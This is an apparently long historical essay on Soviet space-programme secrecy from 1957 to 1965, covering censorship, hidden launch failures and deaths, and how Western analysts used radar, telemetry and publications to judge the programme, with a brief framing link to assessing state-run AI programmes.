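# Soviet space secrecy, hidden failures and the judging of closed AI programmes

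## How the Soviet space programme was run, kept secret and watched

The Soviet space programme put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit in October 1957 and the first human, Yuri Gagarin, in April 1961. It competed with the American programme for prestige through the 1960s and lost the race to land people on the Moon. Throughout those years the Soviet government publicised its successes as widely as it could and hid almost everything else, including the engineers' names, the rockets' appearance, the launch site and the failed flights. Foreign governments and the foreign public had to judge the programme from the small part they could see.

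Outside observers got some things right about the Soviet space programme and much wrong. Their judgements can now be checked because the Soviet archives began to open after 1988. The historian Asif Siddiqi (2000) recalls in *Challenge to Apollo* that outsiders before then had only the official media, rumour and speculation. People now assessing AI programmes that a state runs, funds or can direct, above all China's, face a similar problem and have no opened archive to check their conclusions against.

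### Rival bureaus inside the missile industry

After Sputnik the United States set up a civilian agency, NASA, to run its space exploration. The Soviet Union had no such agency, and its rockets and spacecraft came from design bureaus (OKBs), engineering organisations within the defence industry, each under a chief designer. Sergei Korolev headed the most important of them, OKB-1. Until the mid-1960s OKB-1 worked mainly on the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead between the superpowers. Korolev's engineers started from German wartime missiles and, as his deputy Boris Chertok describes in *Rockets and People*, soon outgrew them. By the late 1950s they had the R-7, the world's first ICBM, and versions of it launched Sputnik and Gagarin.

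Other chief designers had their own patrons and plans. Valentin Glushko, who built rocket engines, fell out with Korolev during the 1960s. Vladimir Chelomei's OKB-52 developed cruise missiles, then ICBMs and the Proton space launcher, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Key figures in the Russian space program*. Mikhail Yangel ran a competing missile bureau in Ukraine. For each mission the government formed a temporary State Commission of senior people from its various branches. A Military-Industrial Commission supervised the whole arms industry, but no single body was responsible for spaceflight. Barry (1996), in *The Missile Design Bureaux and Soviet Manned Space Policy, 1953-1970*, examined evidence, new since 1989, that several chief designers played a pivotal part in making policy on crewed flight. This evidence contradicted much of what Western scholars had believed about Soviet politics.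 If it is right, the programme had no fully unified plan for outsiders to find.

The Academy of Sciences supplied the space programme's public spokesmen but did little of the work. This misled people at home and abroad about who ran it. Young Soviet volunteers for spaceflight wrote to the Academy, and their letters ended up at a Defence Ministry institute that studied nuclear missiles. In the month of Gagarin's flight, the CIA still thought that a commission under the Academy's Astronomy Council directed the programme, as Siddiqi (2008) recounts in *Soviet rocket man was known in West*. The commission was a cover that Soviet officials had used to publicise their part in an international scientific year.

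### The censors

Glavlit, the main censorship office, dated from 1922 and worked from secret lists of forbidden subjects. Siddiqi describes how it dealt with space in a chapter of *Into the Cosmos*, by Andrews and Siddiqi (2011). The announcement of Sputnik set the pattern. It gave abundant technical data on the satellite and its path, but not who had built it, what rocket had carried it or where it was launched.

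Glavlit left most of the detailed work on space to specialists. The central figure was Yuri Mozzhorin, an artillery colonel and deputy director of the missile institute that received the volunteers' letters. He drafted the announcements that TASS, the state news agency, put out. He prepared three versions before Gagarin's flight, and radio stations, television stations and TASS each received them in separate sealed envelopes. One reported complete success, one the cosmonaut's death, and one an emergency landing on foreign soil. Editors had orders to open the envelope that applied and destroy the others.

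A government decree of July 1968 made Mozzhorin's role official. He and a colleague, Anatolii Eremenko, vetted every book, newspaper article, poster, postage stamp and museum placard about space. Even so, small questions still went to Soviet leaders, who took eighteen months to agree on which parts of the Vostok, Gagarin's type of spacecraft, they could exhibit abroad. In 1967 Mozzhorin had nearly lost his post after approving an article in which a general mentioned that military officers operated the programme's ground facilities. Censors had more to fear from releasing information than from withholding it, so Mozzhorin's group usually cut even harmless material. An omission was therefore weak evidence that the missing fact was important.

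The launch site got its false name when Soviet officials sought to register Gagarin's flight as a world record. They had to tell the international aeronautical federation where the flight began, but would not name the real site, Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, because it was an ICBM test range. Two junior officers picked a plausible town from a map, Baikonur, some 300 kilometres away. Soviet media repeated the false location for more than two decades, although Western observers knew the true one in the 1960s.

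The authorities controlled images in the same way. Retouchers removed Grigorii Neliubov from a photograph of Gagarin because he was a cosmonaut who had not yet flown, and so the state did not officially acknowledge him. In July 1961 the authorities displayed a "Vostok" with a tail fin that the real craft lacked. Censors banned one of the painter Andrei Sokolov's pictures of a rocket in flight without telling him why. Sokolov had no access to secrets, but he learned years later that the picture was too close to the truth.

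### Three ways of shaping the story

Siddiqi groups these practices into three strategies. The censors removed chance and failure from the story, let the public see very few people and objects, and kept to a single master narrative.

To hide failures, the Soviet authorities did not announce launches that failed to reach orbit, and when a flight ended early, TASS said that it had been planned that way. They also said nothing about future missions, so outsiders could not tell when one was late. Foreigners may not have realised at the time how much information this denied them, since delays are among the best public signs that a large engineering project is in trouble.

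Under limited visibility, the people who ran the programme could not speak for it. The press referred to Korolev only as "the chief designer". He and Glushko wrote for newspapers and journals under pen names, Korolev as "Professor K. Sergeyev", while academicians such as Leonid Sedov and Anatoliy Blagonravov, who had only a marginal role in the work, toured the world as its supposed leaders. The cosmonauts appeared in public but could not describe their ships or pose beside them. When a reporter asked Gagarin at his first press conference about the next flight, he said it would come "when it is necessary". The space journalist Yaroslav Golovanov wrote in his diary that the most interesting thing he had learned there was Gagarin's weight.

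The master narrative had a few heroes and fixed episodes, and it left nothing unresolved. After Gagarin's flight, a film crew had Korolev repeat into a microphone the words he had spoken over the radio during the launch. Officials were still controlling the story in the early 1980s, when Mozzhorin delayed an encyclopedia of spaceflight because he considered it too generous to Western achievements. Glushko objected that playing these down would diminish the Soviet ones, but he lost the argument. The book came out three years late, with the American entries cut.

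### Why hide so much?

The secrecy was partly ordinary military caution. The bureaus that built Sputnik also built the missiles, and a government has good reason to keep the details of its missiles from an enemy. Secrecy about space was strictest under the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, even though he was giving writers and artists more freedom than they had enjoyed for decades, because those were also the years of the missile race.

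Military need does not explain the rest of the secrecy, though. Foreign analysts had seen through the false place name Baikonur, so it hid nothing from them, and Siddiqi concludes that it was mainly meant to persuade Soviet citizens that their space programme was peaceful and the American one was not. He also stresses privilege, because secrecy shielded a very expensive sector from citizens who might have preferred better living standards, and shielded the designers from one another. The designers routinely hid their plans from industrial managers and party leaders, or exaggerated their results to them. The distortion foreigners faced therefore began inside the system, and it misled Soviet leaders too.

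Secrecy also hid weakness. Golovanov half-joked, in a remark preserved in the Andrews and Siddiqi volume, that secrecy was necessary at first "so that no one would overtake us", and after the Americans had done so, "so that no one knew that we had been overtaken". An outside analyst who hears nothing about a Moon rocket cannot tell from the silence alone whether the rocket is nearly ready or has just blown up. In the early 1960s, when one success after another made the front pages, people tended to assume that the silence hid further successes.

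### What outsiders had to go on

Official statements were the easiest source to get but the hardest to use, because Soviet speakers and newspapers deliberately spread misinformation, as David (2016) notes in *Soviet Missile and Space Programs in the President's Daily Brief*. Confident talk about future flights was also a tool of policy. Analysts got better evidence from the incidental details of this material than from its message. Richelson (2015), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Soviet Space Program*, describes how CIA photo-interpreters used two Soviet documentaries about Gagarin and his successor Gherman Titov to map the launch facilities. The catch-all label "Cosmos" was meant to obscure what satellites were for, but another analyst showed that the wording of their announcements revealed their missions.

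Scientific and technical publications were more honest, because their authors were writing for colleagues who needed the facts. The Soviet magazine *Radio* printed Sputnik's transmission frequencies in June 1957, four months before launch, so that amateurs could listen in. American specialists overlooked this and expected a different frequency. *Soviet Communications Journals as Sources of Intelligence*, an article in a journal of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service, recounts the mistake ruefully. It rates such magazines as reliable once the reader allows for a small "bragging factor".

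Outsiders could uncover some secrets by reading Soviet publications closely. In 1964 researchers at the Library of Congress identified the chief designer from a book that Soviet censors had approved. Its author let slip that the designer had read a paper at a 1935 conference and had posted his recent book to the spaceflight pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who did not know the designer's address. Only two Soviet authors had published substantial books on rocketry in 1934 and 1935. Tsiolkovsky already corresponded with one of them, which left Korolev. The researchers checked the answer against several hundred other publications and found nothing that contradicted it.

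But analysts could learn from publications only about the fields in which people published. In December 1964 CIA analysts could list more than a hundred researchers in Soviet space medicine, with their institutes, but the top box on their organisation chart was one they had marked as hypothetical. The Space Review's *The Soviet space program as seen from Washington, 1964–1968* attributes the contrast to the fact that doctors wrote papers and went to congresses, while the engineers worked in anonymous bureaus. Analysts therefore risked mistaking the visible part of the programme for the whole.

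Radar made it hard for the Soviet Union to conceal a flight. Stations in countries such as Turkey and Iran detected launches and followed trajectories, while other radars fixed the orbits of satellites and helped analysts estimate their size. In December 1966 American officials listed two launches that Moscow had never acknowledged. When a similar launch followed, the Soviet government announced it. *Russia May Be Testing the Re-entry of Weapons from Space*, a press report in the CIA's files, says this was presumably because denial had become pointless. Radar showed an object's path and rough dimensions, but analysts had to infer its purpose.

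Telemetry, the stream of measurements that a rocket radios to its own engineers, said much more about the machine. The CIA's David Brandwein explains in *Telemetry Analysis* how analysts read it without the key that told Soviet engineers which channel carried which measurement. They began with acceleration, because physics dictates its shape. A rocket stage with constant thrust gets lighter as it burns fuel, so it accelerates faster and faster along the curve

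a × (K1 − t) = K2

where a is acceleration and t is the time since ignition. K1 is the stage's starting weight divided by the rate at which it burns propellant, and K2 is the thrust divided by that same rate. When t reaches K1 the formula has burnt away the entire rocket, and acceleration becomes infinite. In Brandwein's example a second stage ignites at 105 seconds and shuts down at 250, and the curve, if one extends it, reaches infinity at 308. The 145 seconds of burning correspond to the propellant and the missing 58 seconds to whatever was left, meaning the empty stage and its payload. What was left therefore weighed 40 per cent as much as the propellant, and the payload must have weighed less than that.

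This is a ratio, so it holds for a small rocket or an enormous one, and the analyst needs one absolute figure from another source to get tonnes. The rate at which fuel sloshed in a tank indicated the tank's diameter, and the relative speed at which the two tanks emptied narrowed down the propellants. But the listening stations usually missed the first part of the flight, because the launch was almost always below their horizon. Brandwein also warned that one wrong identification would introduce errors into every later finding that relied on it. American analysts had years of telemetry and radar data on the R-7, which they called the SS-6. Even so, CIA's *The Case of SS6* records that they could assess Soviet rocket technology directly and extensively only once the Soviet Union put the rocket on display.

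Intercepted messages between people had been important since the early 1950s, before telemetry was. An NSA history, *The Soviet Land-Based Ballistic Missile Program, 1945-1972*, credits intercepted signals of all kinds with most of what the United States knew about Soviet missiles in the later part of the period it covers. Interception works only if somebody transmits and the listener is tuned to the signal. Richelson recounts how American analysts searched for 21 years for a radio link that they were convinced Soviet planetary probes were using. They found it only in November 1983.

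Satellite photographs arrived in August 1960 with CORONA, which covered huge areas and by 1963 could at best show objects about ten feet across. GAMBIT, from 1963, covered smaller areas but could show objects two feet across. The pictures were excellent for anything large and fixed, so analysts could count missile silos, find factories and watch a launch pad being built long before anything flew from it. Photographs could not show whether an engine worked, and they rarely showed rockets, which spent most of their time indoors. David calls one GAMBIT picture among the few to show vehicles outside their storage buildings or on a pad.

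Human sources were the earliest, but by the 1960s they mattered least. Until the early 1950s, people who had fled to West Germany were the only intelligence source on the Soviet missile programme, according to the National Security Archive (2020). German specialists whom the Soviet Union had taken east after the war added more when they came home, but nearly all had left by 1953 and their knowledge became outdated. In 1960 the CIA could identify Korolev as a chief designer in 1951 but could not say what he had done since. Defectors posed a different problem. Grigoriy Tokayev, a former Soviet officer, correctly linked Korolev to Sputnik in a London lecture in 1961, but he also greatly exaggerated his own part in Soviet rocketry, and few people took notice.

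Most of this evidence reached only officials with security clearances. In September 1962 the acting head of the CIA, Marshall Carter, sent President Kennedy a fact sheet on failed Soviet attempts to reach Mars and Venus. Carter thought the government could declassify it, but worried that publication would lead the press to ask how much else the United States knew. NASA was to use the information "obliquely". The public continued to judge the programme mostly by what the Soviet government chose to announce.

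## The run of space firsts, 1957–1965, and the failures kept from the public

Between October 1957 and March 1965 the Soviet Union orbited the first satellite and the first animal, and was the first to hit the Moon and to photograph its far side. It then sent up the first man, the first woman, the first crew of more than one person and the first person to leave a spacecraft in flight. Nothing in the archives opened since 1988 has overturned these claims. But Soviet officials did not tell the public how often similar flights failed, what risks the crews ran or how hastily a small group of engineers had improvised some of the missions.

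### Three Sputniks in eight months

Korolev originally planned to begin with "Object D", an orbiting laboratory of more than a tonne, rather than a metal ball. Siddiqi recounts that Korolev's bureau spent 1956 designing it, but the work fell behind when subcontractors delivered parts that did not fit, and tests showed that the R-7's engines were slightly too inefficient for such a load. Korolev had also heard about an American army rocket that flew 5,300 kilometres from Florida in September 1956. He mistook the flight for a secret attempt to launch a satellite, although the rocket could have reached orbit with a live upper stage. In January 1957 he asked permission to launch something much simpler first.

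Sputnik 1 weighed 83.6 kilograms, including 51 kilograms for the power supply, and its main equipment was a pair of radio transmitters. Korolev brought the launch forward by two days, to 4 October. He had learned that American delegates would present a paper called "Satellite over the Planet" in Washington on the 6th, and he thought they had timed it to coincide with an American launch. The KGB assured him that they had not. Korolev misread the American project even though it was fairly open, so secrecy cannot have been the only cause of bad judgements in this race.

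*Pravda* did not make Sputnik's launch its main headline. The public heard nothing of the flight's faults. Several engines were slow to fire, which could have stopped the launch. A system that controlled the emptying of the tanks failed after 16 seconds, and the main engine cut out a second early, so the orbit peaked about 80 kilometres lower than planned. Officials also did not mention that the dummy warheads had disintegrated on both of the R-7's successful test flights, in August and September. A satellite, unlike a warhead, does not have to survive re-entry, so putting Sputnik into orbit did not show that the R-7 could deliver a bomb.

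Sputnik 2, which weighed 508.3 kilograms, followed on 3 November with a dog, Laika, on board. The engineers had built it in less than a month, with no means of bringing her back. The cabin overheated, and the world did not learn how she died. Some forty years after the flight, Siddiqi came across an internet discussion in which people still disagreed about whether she had suffocated, been poisoned or burned up. Siddiqi wrote in 2000 that she died from the heat on the fourth day, but the Russian scientist Dimitri Malashenkov reported in 2002 that she had lived only a few hours.

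Object D finally reached orbit in May 1958 as Sputnik 3, weighing 1,327 kilograms and carrying twelve experiments. An identical craft had been lost in April when its rocket broke up after 96.5 seconds, and the Soviet press did not report the loss. Sputnik 3's data recorder failed, so scientists received measurements only while the satellite was passing over a ground station. They could not prove that the band of radiation they had detected ran all the way round the Earth, and the United States took credit for a major discovery.

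The number of instruments on Sputnik 3 startled Western scientists. Few of them suspected that the first three Sputniks were one-off efforts, pushed through by a handful of anonymous engineers. Siddiqi even says that no Soviet space programme existed in 1957, since there were no long-range goals or financial planning. Outsiders saw three successes in eight months and reasonably, but wrongly, inferred a plan.

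### A heavy rocket and a narrow lead

Soviet rockets could lift much more than American ones. Explorer 1, the first American satellite, weighed about 14 kilograms when it reached orbit at the end of January 1958. Vanguard 1, which followed in March, weighed about 1.5. Sputnik 3 was nearly a hundred times as heavy as Explorer 1. The gap was similar for early Moon probes. The Soviet Luna 1 weighed 361 kilograms, and the American Pioneer 4 weighed 6.

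Soviet designers made the R-7 large because their hydrogen bomb was still very heavy when they settled the missile's dimensions in 1953 and 1954, and they needed to send about five and a half tonnes to another continent. The Americans fixed the design of their first ICBM, the Atlas, after their physicists had learned to make much lighter hydrogen bombs, so it could weigh less than half as much as the R-7. The Soviet lead in launching satellites therefore came partly from being behind in warhead design. The R-7's size made it a good space launcher, but it also made it a poor weapon, with expensive, conspicuous launch pads and a long fuelling time.

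With a third stage, the rocket could orbit a crewed ship of about 4.7 tonnes, more than three times the weight of the American Mercury capsule. The Americans exceeded that weight in January 1964, when a Saturn I rocket put about 17 tonnes into orbit, although most of that was the rocket's empty upper stage.

The Soviet Union led by only months. According to Siddiqi, the United States could have launched a satellite by early 1957 if not for institutional and political obstacles. In February 1961 NASA's engineers wanted to put an astronaut on the next flight of the Redstone, a smaller rocket that could carry a capsule briefly into space but not into orbit. Wernher von Braun, the German-born head of the Redstone team, asked for one more test without a pilot, which delayed the first American flight from 25 April to early May. Gagarin flew on 12 April. Without the extra test, Gagarin would still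 have been the first person in orbit, but the first American would have reached space less than two weeks after him.

The same rocket also failed often. Before Gagarin's flight, the basic R-7 had flown sixteen times with the type of third stage he would use, and eight of those flights had failed.

### The Moon and the planets

Failures were most frequent among Soviet probes to the Moon, Mars and Venus. Luna 1, launched in January 1959, was the first craft to escape Earth's gravity. Soviet media celebrated it as an artificial planet circling the Sun but did not say that it was meant to hit the Moon. Drew Ex Machina's *The Dream* (2024), an article on a spaceflight history site, describes the frustrating and completely secret failures before this flight. NASA (2013) counts three such failures in 1958 and one more in 1959 before Luna 2 struck the Moon that September. In October, Luna 3 photographed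 the Moon's far side.

Luna 2 hit the Moon one day before Khrushchev arrived in the United States for a state visit, and he gave President Eisenhower a copy of the Soviet emblems it had carried. By then Americans had watched most of their own Moon probes fail, but they had no way of knowing that Soviet probes had done just as badly in 1958.

To send probes to the planets, Korolev's bureau added a fourth stage to the R-7 and called the new rocket the Molniya. The rocket first put the probe and the fourth stage into low Earth orbit. Partway round, the fourth stage was meant to fire and send the probe towards its planet. If the stage did not fire, the probe stayed near the Earth, where Western radar could track it. According to Drew Ex Machina's *The Soviet Zond Missions of 1963-65* (2019), faults in this launcher caused eight of the ten planetary probes launched between 1960 and 1962 to fail.

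Soviet officials described a Venus probe stranded in Earth orbit in February 1961 as a "heavy satellite", presenting the failure as a record for weight. They said nothing about the five probes that failed in the second half of 1962. One of these broke up in orbit on 24 October, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, and by some accounts the American early-warning radar in Alaska picked up the debris and caused a brief fear of attack. From November 1963 they gave stranded probes numbers in the Cosmos series.

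Some probes that left the Earth also got vague names. Zond 1, launched in April 1964, was the first lander sent to Venus, according to Drew Ex Machina's *Zond 1* (2020). "Zond" simply means "probe". Because the craft had no stated destination, the public would not know if it failed to arrive.

Historians can now list these flights one by one, as Siddiqi did in *Deep Space Chronicle* (2002). The table covers launches towards the Moon, Mars and Venus, and test flights of the same types of craft. A mission counts as failed if it missed its main aim. Luna 1 and Pioneer 4 are therefore counted as failures, because they passed too far from the Moon, although both escaped Earth's gravity.

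| Year | Soviet launches | Announced as probes | Announced as something else | Not announced | Soviet missions failed | US launches | US missions failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1959 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1960 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1961 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1962 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 1963 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
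| 1964 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 1965 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 39 | 15 | 5 | 19 | 36 | 21 | 16 |

Up to the end of 1961, both countries were doing badly with space probes. The Soviet Union had succeeded in two of thirteen attempts and the United States in none of ten. But the Soviet public record included only four probes, two of them successful, while all ten American failures were public. A newspaper reader would have concluded that only the Soviet Union had mastered the technique.

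The distortion was more serious from 1962 to 1965. The Americans succeeded in five of eleven attempts, including the first useful visits to Venus and Mars, while the Soviet Union succeeded only once in 26 launches, with a test craft that photographed the Moon. The Americans had taken the lead, but the public could not see how large it was because fifteen of the 26 Soviet launches either went unannounced or carried a Cosmos number. The public could see some of the failures, as when four announced Luna probes in a row failed to land softly on the Moon between May and December 1965, though TASS could report these only in guarded language.

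The table is unfair to the Soviet programme in one respect, because its engineers were attempting more, including landings on Venus and Mars when the Americans planned only to fly past. They also launched more often, because a planet is within reach for only a few weeks at a time and they tried to send several craft in each of these windows. In 1962 the windows for Venus and Mars came almost back to back. Drew Ex Machina's *You Can't Fail Unless You Try* (2017) describes a bureau already busy with crewed ships, Moon landers and military work, under added pressure to reach Venus before NASA's Mariner. Mariner 2 reached Venus first, flying past it in December 1962.

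### Deaths on the ground

The worst disaster of these years happened in a missile programme that was not directly connected with space exploration. On 24 October 1960 Mikhail Yangel's bureau was preparing the first flight of its R-16, an ICBM meant to replace the R-7 as a weapon. The missile burned toxic propellants that ignite on contact with each other. A leak had delayed the launch by a day, and the commission in charge had the repairs done with the tanks full. About 200 people were near the pad, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the missile forces, who had dismissed a suggestion that he leave.

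Half an hour before the planned launch, a fault in the missile's control system started the second-stage engine. Its exhaust burned into the full tanks of the stage below. Yangel survived because he had gone into a bunker to smoke. Rescuers identified Nedelin's body by his medal. Siddiqi puts the death toll at 126, but published figures range from 92 to 165.

The government said that Nedelin had died in an air crash and kept to that story until early 1989. Survivors were not free to talk about the explosion until 1990. Some of the truth had got out in December 1960, when an Italian news agency, Continentale, reported that a rocket explosion had killed Nedelin and about a hundred others. But a year earlier the same agency had published a story about dead cosmonauts that was almost certainly false. A reader in 1960 had little reason to believe one report and reject the other.

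The explosion also delayed work on the first manned space flight, which a secret decree of 11 October 1960 had set for December. Nedelin had chaired the flight's commission, and many of the bureaus that worked on the R-16 also supplied the Vostok spacecraft, so work stopped for more than two weeks. The tests then went badly. On 1 December a Vostok carrying two dogs fired its braking engine too briefly and was going to land outside Soviet territory. An explosive charge, fitted to keep the craft out of foreign hands, destroyed it and killed the dogs. The Soviet press said the craft had burned up after entering the atmosphere at the wrong angle.

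Three weeks later another test craft failed to reach orbit and came down in Siberia, some 3,500 kilometres from the launch site. Its self-destruct charge was set to go off 60 hours after landing. The search party, waist-deep in snow, reached the capsule after the 60 hours had passed and found that a burnt cable had disarmed the charge. Both dogs aboard were alive. Korolev, whose name was a state secret, wanted to announce this failure, but the State Commission overruled him.

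Valentin Bondarenko, the youngest cosmonaut trainee at 24, died on 23 March 1961 after a fire on the tenth day of a fifteen-day test in a sealed chamber. The air in the chamber was half oxygen, at reduced pressure. He cleaned his skin with an alcohol-soaked cotton pad and threw it away without looking. It landed on a hotplate and caught fire, and the flames spread to his woollen suit because there was so much oxygen. The doctor on duty needed several minutes to open the door. Bondarenko kept saying that nobody else was to blame, and he died eight hours later.

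Soviet readers first learned of Bondarenko in 1986, from a series of articles in *Izvestiya*. Three American astronauts had died in January 1967 in a fire in an Apollo capsule filled with pure oxygen, and people have since wondered whether an honest report of Bondarenko's death would have saved them. Such a report might have added weight to the warnings, but the case that it would have saved the astronauts is weak, because American engineers already had several oxygen fires of their own to learn from.

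### Gagarin's landing

Gagarin took off on 12 April 1961, twenty days after Bondarenko's death. Moscow radio announced the flight 55 minutes later, while he was still in the air. American intelligence already knew of it and was able to verify this Soviet first almost at once. A listening station in Alaska had picked up signals from the spacecraft within about 20 minutes of launch, and later interceptions showed a person moving inside it.

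Officials hid two things about how Gagarin's flight ended. One was that the round cabin did not separate properly from the equipment section behind it after the braking engine fired. A few cables kept them connected, and the two parts spun together for about ten minutes before separating. Gagarin tapped out a signal that all was well and described the episode to the State Commission the next day, but his report stayed secret until 1991. Some Western analysts then concluded that he had nearly died. Siddiqi doubts that his life was in danger, and the analysts seem to have read too much into the first real evidence they had after thirty years of secrecy.

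Soviet officials also hid how Gagarin landed. The Vostok cabin hit the ground too hard for a person inside it, so Gagarin was to eject at about 7,000 metres and come down on his own parachute. The international rules for aviation records required a pilot to land in the craft he took off in. Soviet officials claimed the record anyway, and Gagarin had to lie about his landing at press conferences. The lie protected the record rather than a military secret, and the flight would have been just as historic without the record. Siddiqi dates the first conclusive admission to 1971, three years after Gagarin's death.

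### Tereshkova and the two Voskhods

The Vostok flights that followed looked like steady progress. In August 1962 two of the craft passed within a few kilometres of each other because the launch crews had timed the second launch well. A Vostok could not change its orbit to approach another craft, but some Western newspapers treated the pass as a step towards joining ships in orbit.

Valentina Tereshkova flew in June 1963 and spent almost three days in orbit, longer than all six American Mercury flights combined. The press presented her as proof that Soviet women were equal to men. It did not report that the automatic system for her return was wrongly set and would have pushed her into a higher orbit. Tereshkova noticed, and controllers sent up a correction. She kept quiet about it for decades because, by her account, Korolev had asked her to. Reports that she was ill and performed poorly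 also circulated inside the programme, and she has always disputed them. No other Soviet woman flew until 1982, which suggests that the flight had more to do with being first than with a policy of sending women into space.

According to The Space Review, CIA analysts had established by the end of 1964 that Gagarin trained on a West German centrifuge and Tereshkova on a Swedish one. The Soviet Union had bought some of its training equipment in the West, though it advertised the programme as entirely its own.

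In October 1964, the Soviet Union launched three people in Voskhod 1, five months before the next American spacecraft, Gemini, first carried two. The crew were the pilot Vladimir Komarov, the engineer Konstantin Feoktistov and the doctor Boris Yegorov. Soviet media described a new, roomier ship in which the crew could work without spacesuits. It was in fact a Vostok with the safety equipment taken out, so the censors released no picture of it.

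A Vostok cabin was about 2.3 metres across, and a single ejection seat filled much of it. To fit three men, the designers had to remove the seat and turn the new couches sideways, and even then there was no room for spacesuits. The ejection seat had let the pilot escape if the launcher failed early in the ascent and avoid the hard landing. The designers added a small rocket that fired just above the ground to soften the landing, but they had no replacement for the escape system, so the crew could not have escaped if the launcher had failed in its first moments. Without suits, a leak in the cabin would have killed all three.

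The engineers made one test flight without a crew, six days before the crewed one, and TASS announced it as another Cosmos satellite. The crewed flight lasted a day and went well. Feoktistov had helped design the ship, so he knew what it lacked. The danger was real. In 1971 three cosmonauts in a later type of ship, the Soyuz, were not wearing suits and died when their cabin lost its air.

Voskhod 2 carried Pavel Belyayev and Alexei Leonov in March 1965, with spacesuits and an inflatable airlock. Leonov spent about twelve minutes outside, and television pictures of him floating above the Earth were shown around the world. His spacewalk was again a true first, more than two months before the American Edward White's.

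The public did not hear how nearly the flight went wrong. Three weeks earlier, a Voskhod test craft had blown itself up in orbit after misreading signals from the ground. In space, Leonov's suit swelled so much that he could not get back into the airlock as planned. He let air out before telling the controllers and went in head first. Oxygen then built up in the cabin, creating the risk of a fire like the one that had killed Bondarenko. The automatic landing system failed, so Belyayev had to steer the ship by hand for an extra orbit. According to Leonov's later account, a cable again held the two parts of the ship together during re-entry. They landed hundreds of kilometres off course in a snowbound forest in the Urals and spent two nights there. The first reports described a successful landing near Perm and two healthy cosmonauts.

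After Voskhod 2, no Soviet crew flew for two years, while the Americans launched ten Gemini crews and practised the rendezvous and docking that a Moon landing would require. The Voskhods had won two firsts, but the Soviets did not develop the design further. An observer counting firsts would have put the Soviet Union comfortably ahead in the spring of 1965, even though it had no new ship ready to fly.

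### Did Khrushchev order the firsts?

A common story has Khrushchev demanding stunts and Korolev reluctantly providing them. It fits some of the flights and not others.

Sputnik 1 was Korolev's idea. He lobbied for more than two years before he showed Khrushchev a model in early 1956, at the end of a tour of his missiles. Khrushchev asked whether a satellite would delay the missile. Korolev told him, with some exaggeration, that his engineers need only swap the warhead for a satellite, and Khrushchev replied, "If the main task doesn't suffer, do it." Khrushchev understood too little about rockets to have designed a space programme himself. In his memoirs, excerpted in Time's *On Soviet Missile Development*, he recalls that when he and his colleagues first saw the rockets, they walked round one tapping it, "like peasants in a marketplace", and did not believe that it could fly.

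In 1957 some members of the State Commission still resisted the launch. Korolev proposed letting the party leadership decide whether the country should be first. None of the resisting members wanted to be blamed for missing the chance, so they gave in. Korolev was using Soviet prestige to get what he wanted before Khrushchev had realised how valuable it was.

After Sputnik 1, Khrushchev asked Korolev for another launch in time for the anniversary of the revolution. Accounts conflict, but most agree that Khrushchev chose the date and that Korolev proposed sending a dog. The deadline left no time to test Sputnik 2's cooling system properly. Political timing may also have harmed Sputnik 3. According to one report, Korolev knew that its data recorder might fail but launched anyway, because Khrushchev wanted a success before the Italian elections to help the Communist Party there.

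For Gagarin's flight the roles were reversed. Korolev proposed launching in late April 1961, to coincide with the May Day celebrations. Khrushchev refused to tie the flight to a national holiday, no doubt because a cosmonaut's death would have ruined the celebrations, and told him to choose an earlier or later date. The designers and the defence ministers had asked to send a man into space, and Khrushchev's part was to approve the request.

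By then Korolev needed the firsts more than he had in 1957. Khrushchev had lost patience with the R-7 as a weapon and was giving missile work to Yangel. He told his son that Korolev seemed keener on space records than on defence. Siddiqi judges that Khrushchev's interest in prestige may have been the only asset Korolev had left, so Korolev had to justify his projects partly by their likely effect on the public. That gave him good reason to propose spectacular flights without waiting for orders. The programme went on collecting firsts while the Americans were working on something larger, and Siddiqi (2004) adds that neither Korolev nor Dmitri Ustinov, who ran the Military-Industrial Commission, saw at first how serious the Americans were about the Moon.

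The idea of sending a woman into space came largely from Nikolai Kamanin, the air force general in charge of the cosmonauts, who could not bear the thought of an American woman being first.

The evidence for an order from above is strongest for Voskhod 1. Kamanin's diary for early 1964 describes Korolev's dismay at having to fit three men into a ship built for one. Several engineers later said that Khrushchev had demanded it to outdo Gemini. Khrushchev's son Sergei denied this and said his father did not interfere at that level. After Khrushchev's fall, it suited the engineers to blame him for a reckless flight, and his son wanted to defend him. Kamanin's diary deserves the most weight because he wrote it at the time, but it is better evidence that Korolev was under pressure than that Khrushchev personally chose a crew of three.

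Most likely, Khrushchev wanted successes, sometimes by a certain date, and Korolev and a few others decided what these could be. Khrushchev certainly used them. He telephoned crews in orbit, stood beside the cosmonauts on Red Square, and let people draw conclusions about Soviet missiles from spaceflight. On 12 October 1964 he spoke to the crew of Voskhod 1 from his holiday house on the Black Sea. Two days later his colleagues removed him from power, and other leaders welcomed the crew to Moscow.

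### The cosmonauts who never existed

People were right to suspect the Soviet Union of hiding deaths, but they were usually wrong about which ones. *Did Anyone Actually Fly Into Space Before Yuri Gagarin?*, an article on the popular history site Today I Found Out, collects the best-known stories. The earliest came from Continentale, which in December 1959 named four people it said had been killed on short flights into space in R-5A missiles, though the R-5A was too small to carry a person.

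In May 1960 the American novelist Robert Heinlein heard from army cadets in Lithuania that a man had gone into space that day. An early Vostok had gone up, but it carried a dummy. Two Italian brothers with a home-made listening station, Achille and Gian Judica-Cordiglia, published recordings of what they took to be dying cosmonauts. The speakers ignored radio procedure and made mistakes in Russian that no native speaker would make. The brothers later admitted embellishing or even forging some of the recordings, but stood by most of them.

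Two days before Gagarin's flight, the British communist newspaper *Daily Worker* reported that the test pilot Vladimir Ilyushin had returned from orbit badly injured. Its correspondent, Dennis Ogden, lived in the same Moscow apartment block as Ilyushin, who was recovering from a car crash. Ogden was a loyal communist with no wish to harm the Soviet Union. He had probably linked Ilyushin's visible injuries to rumours of a training accident.

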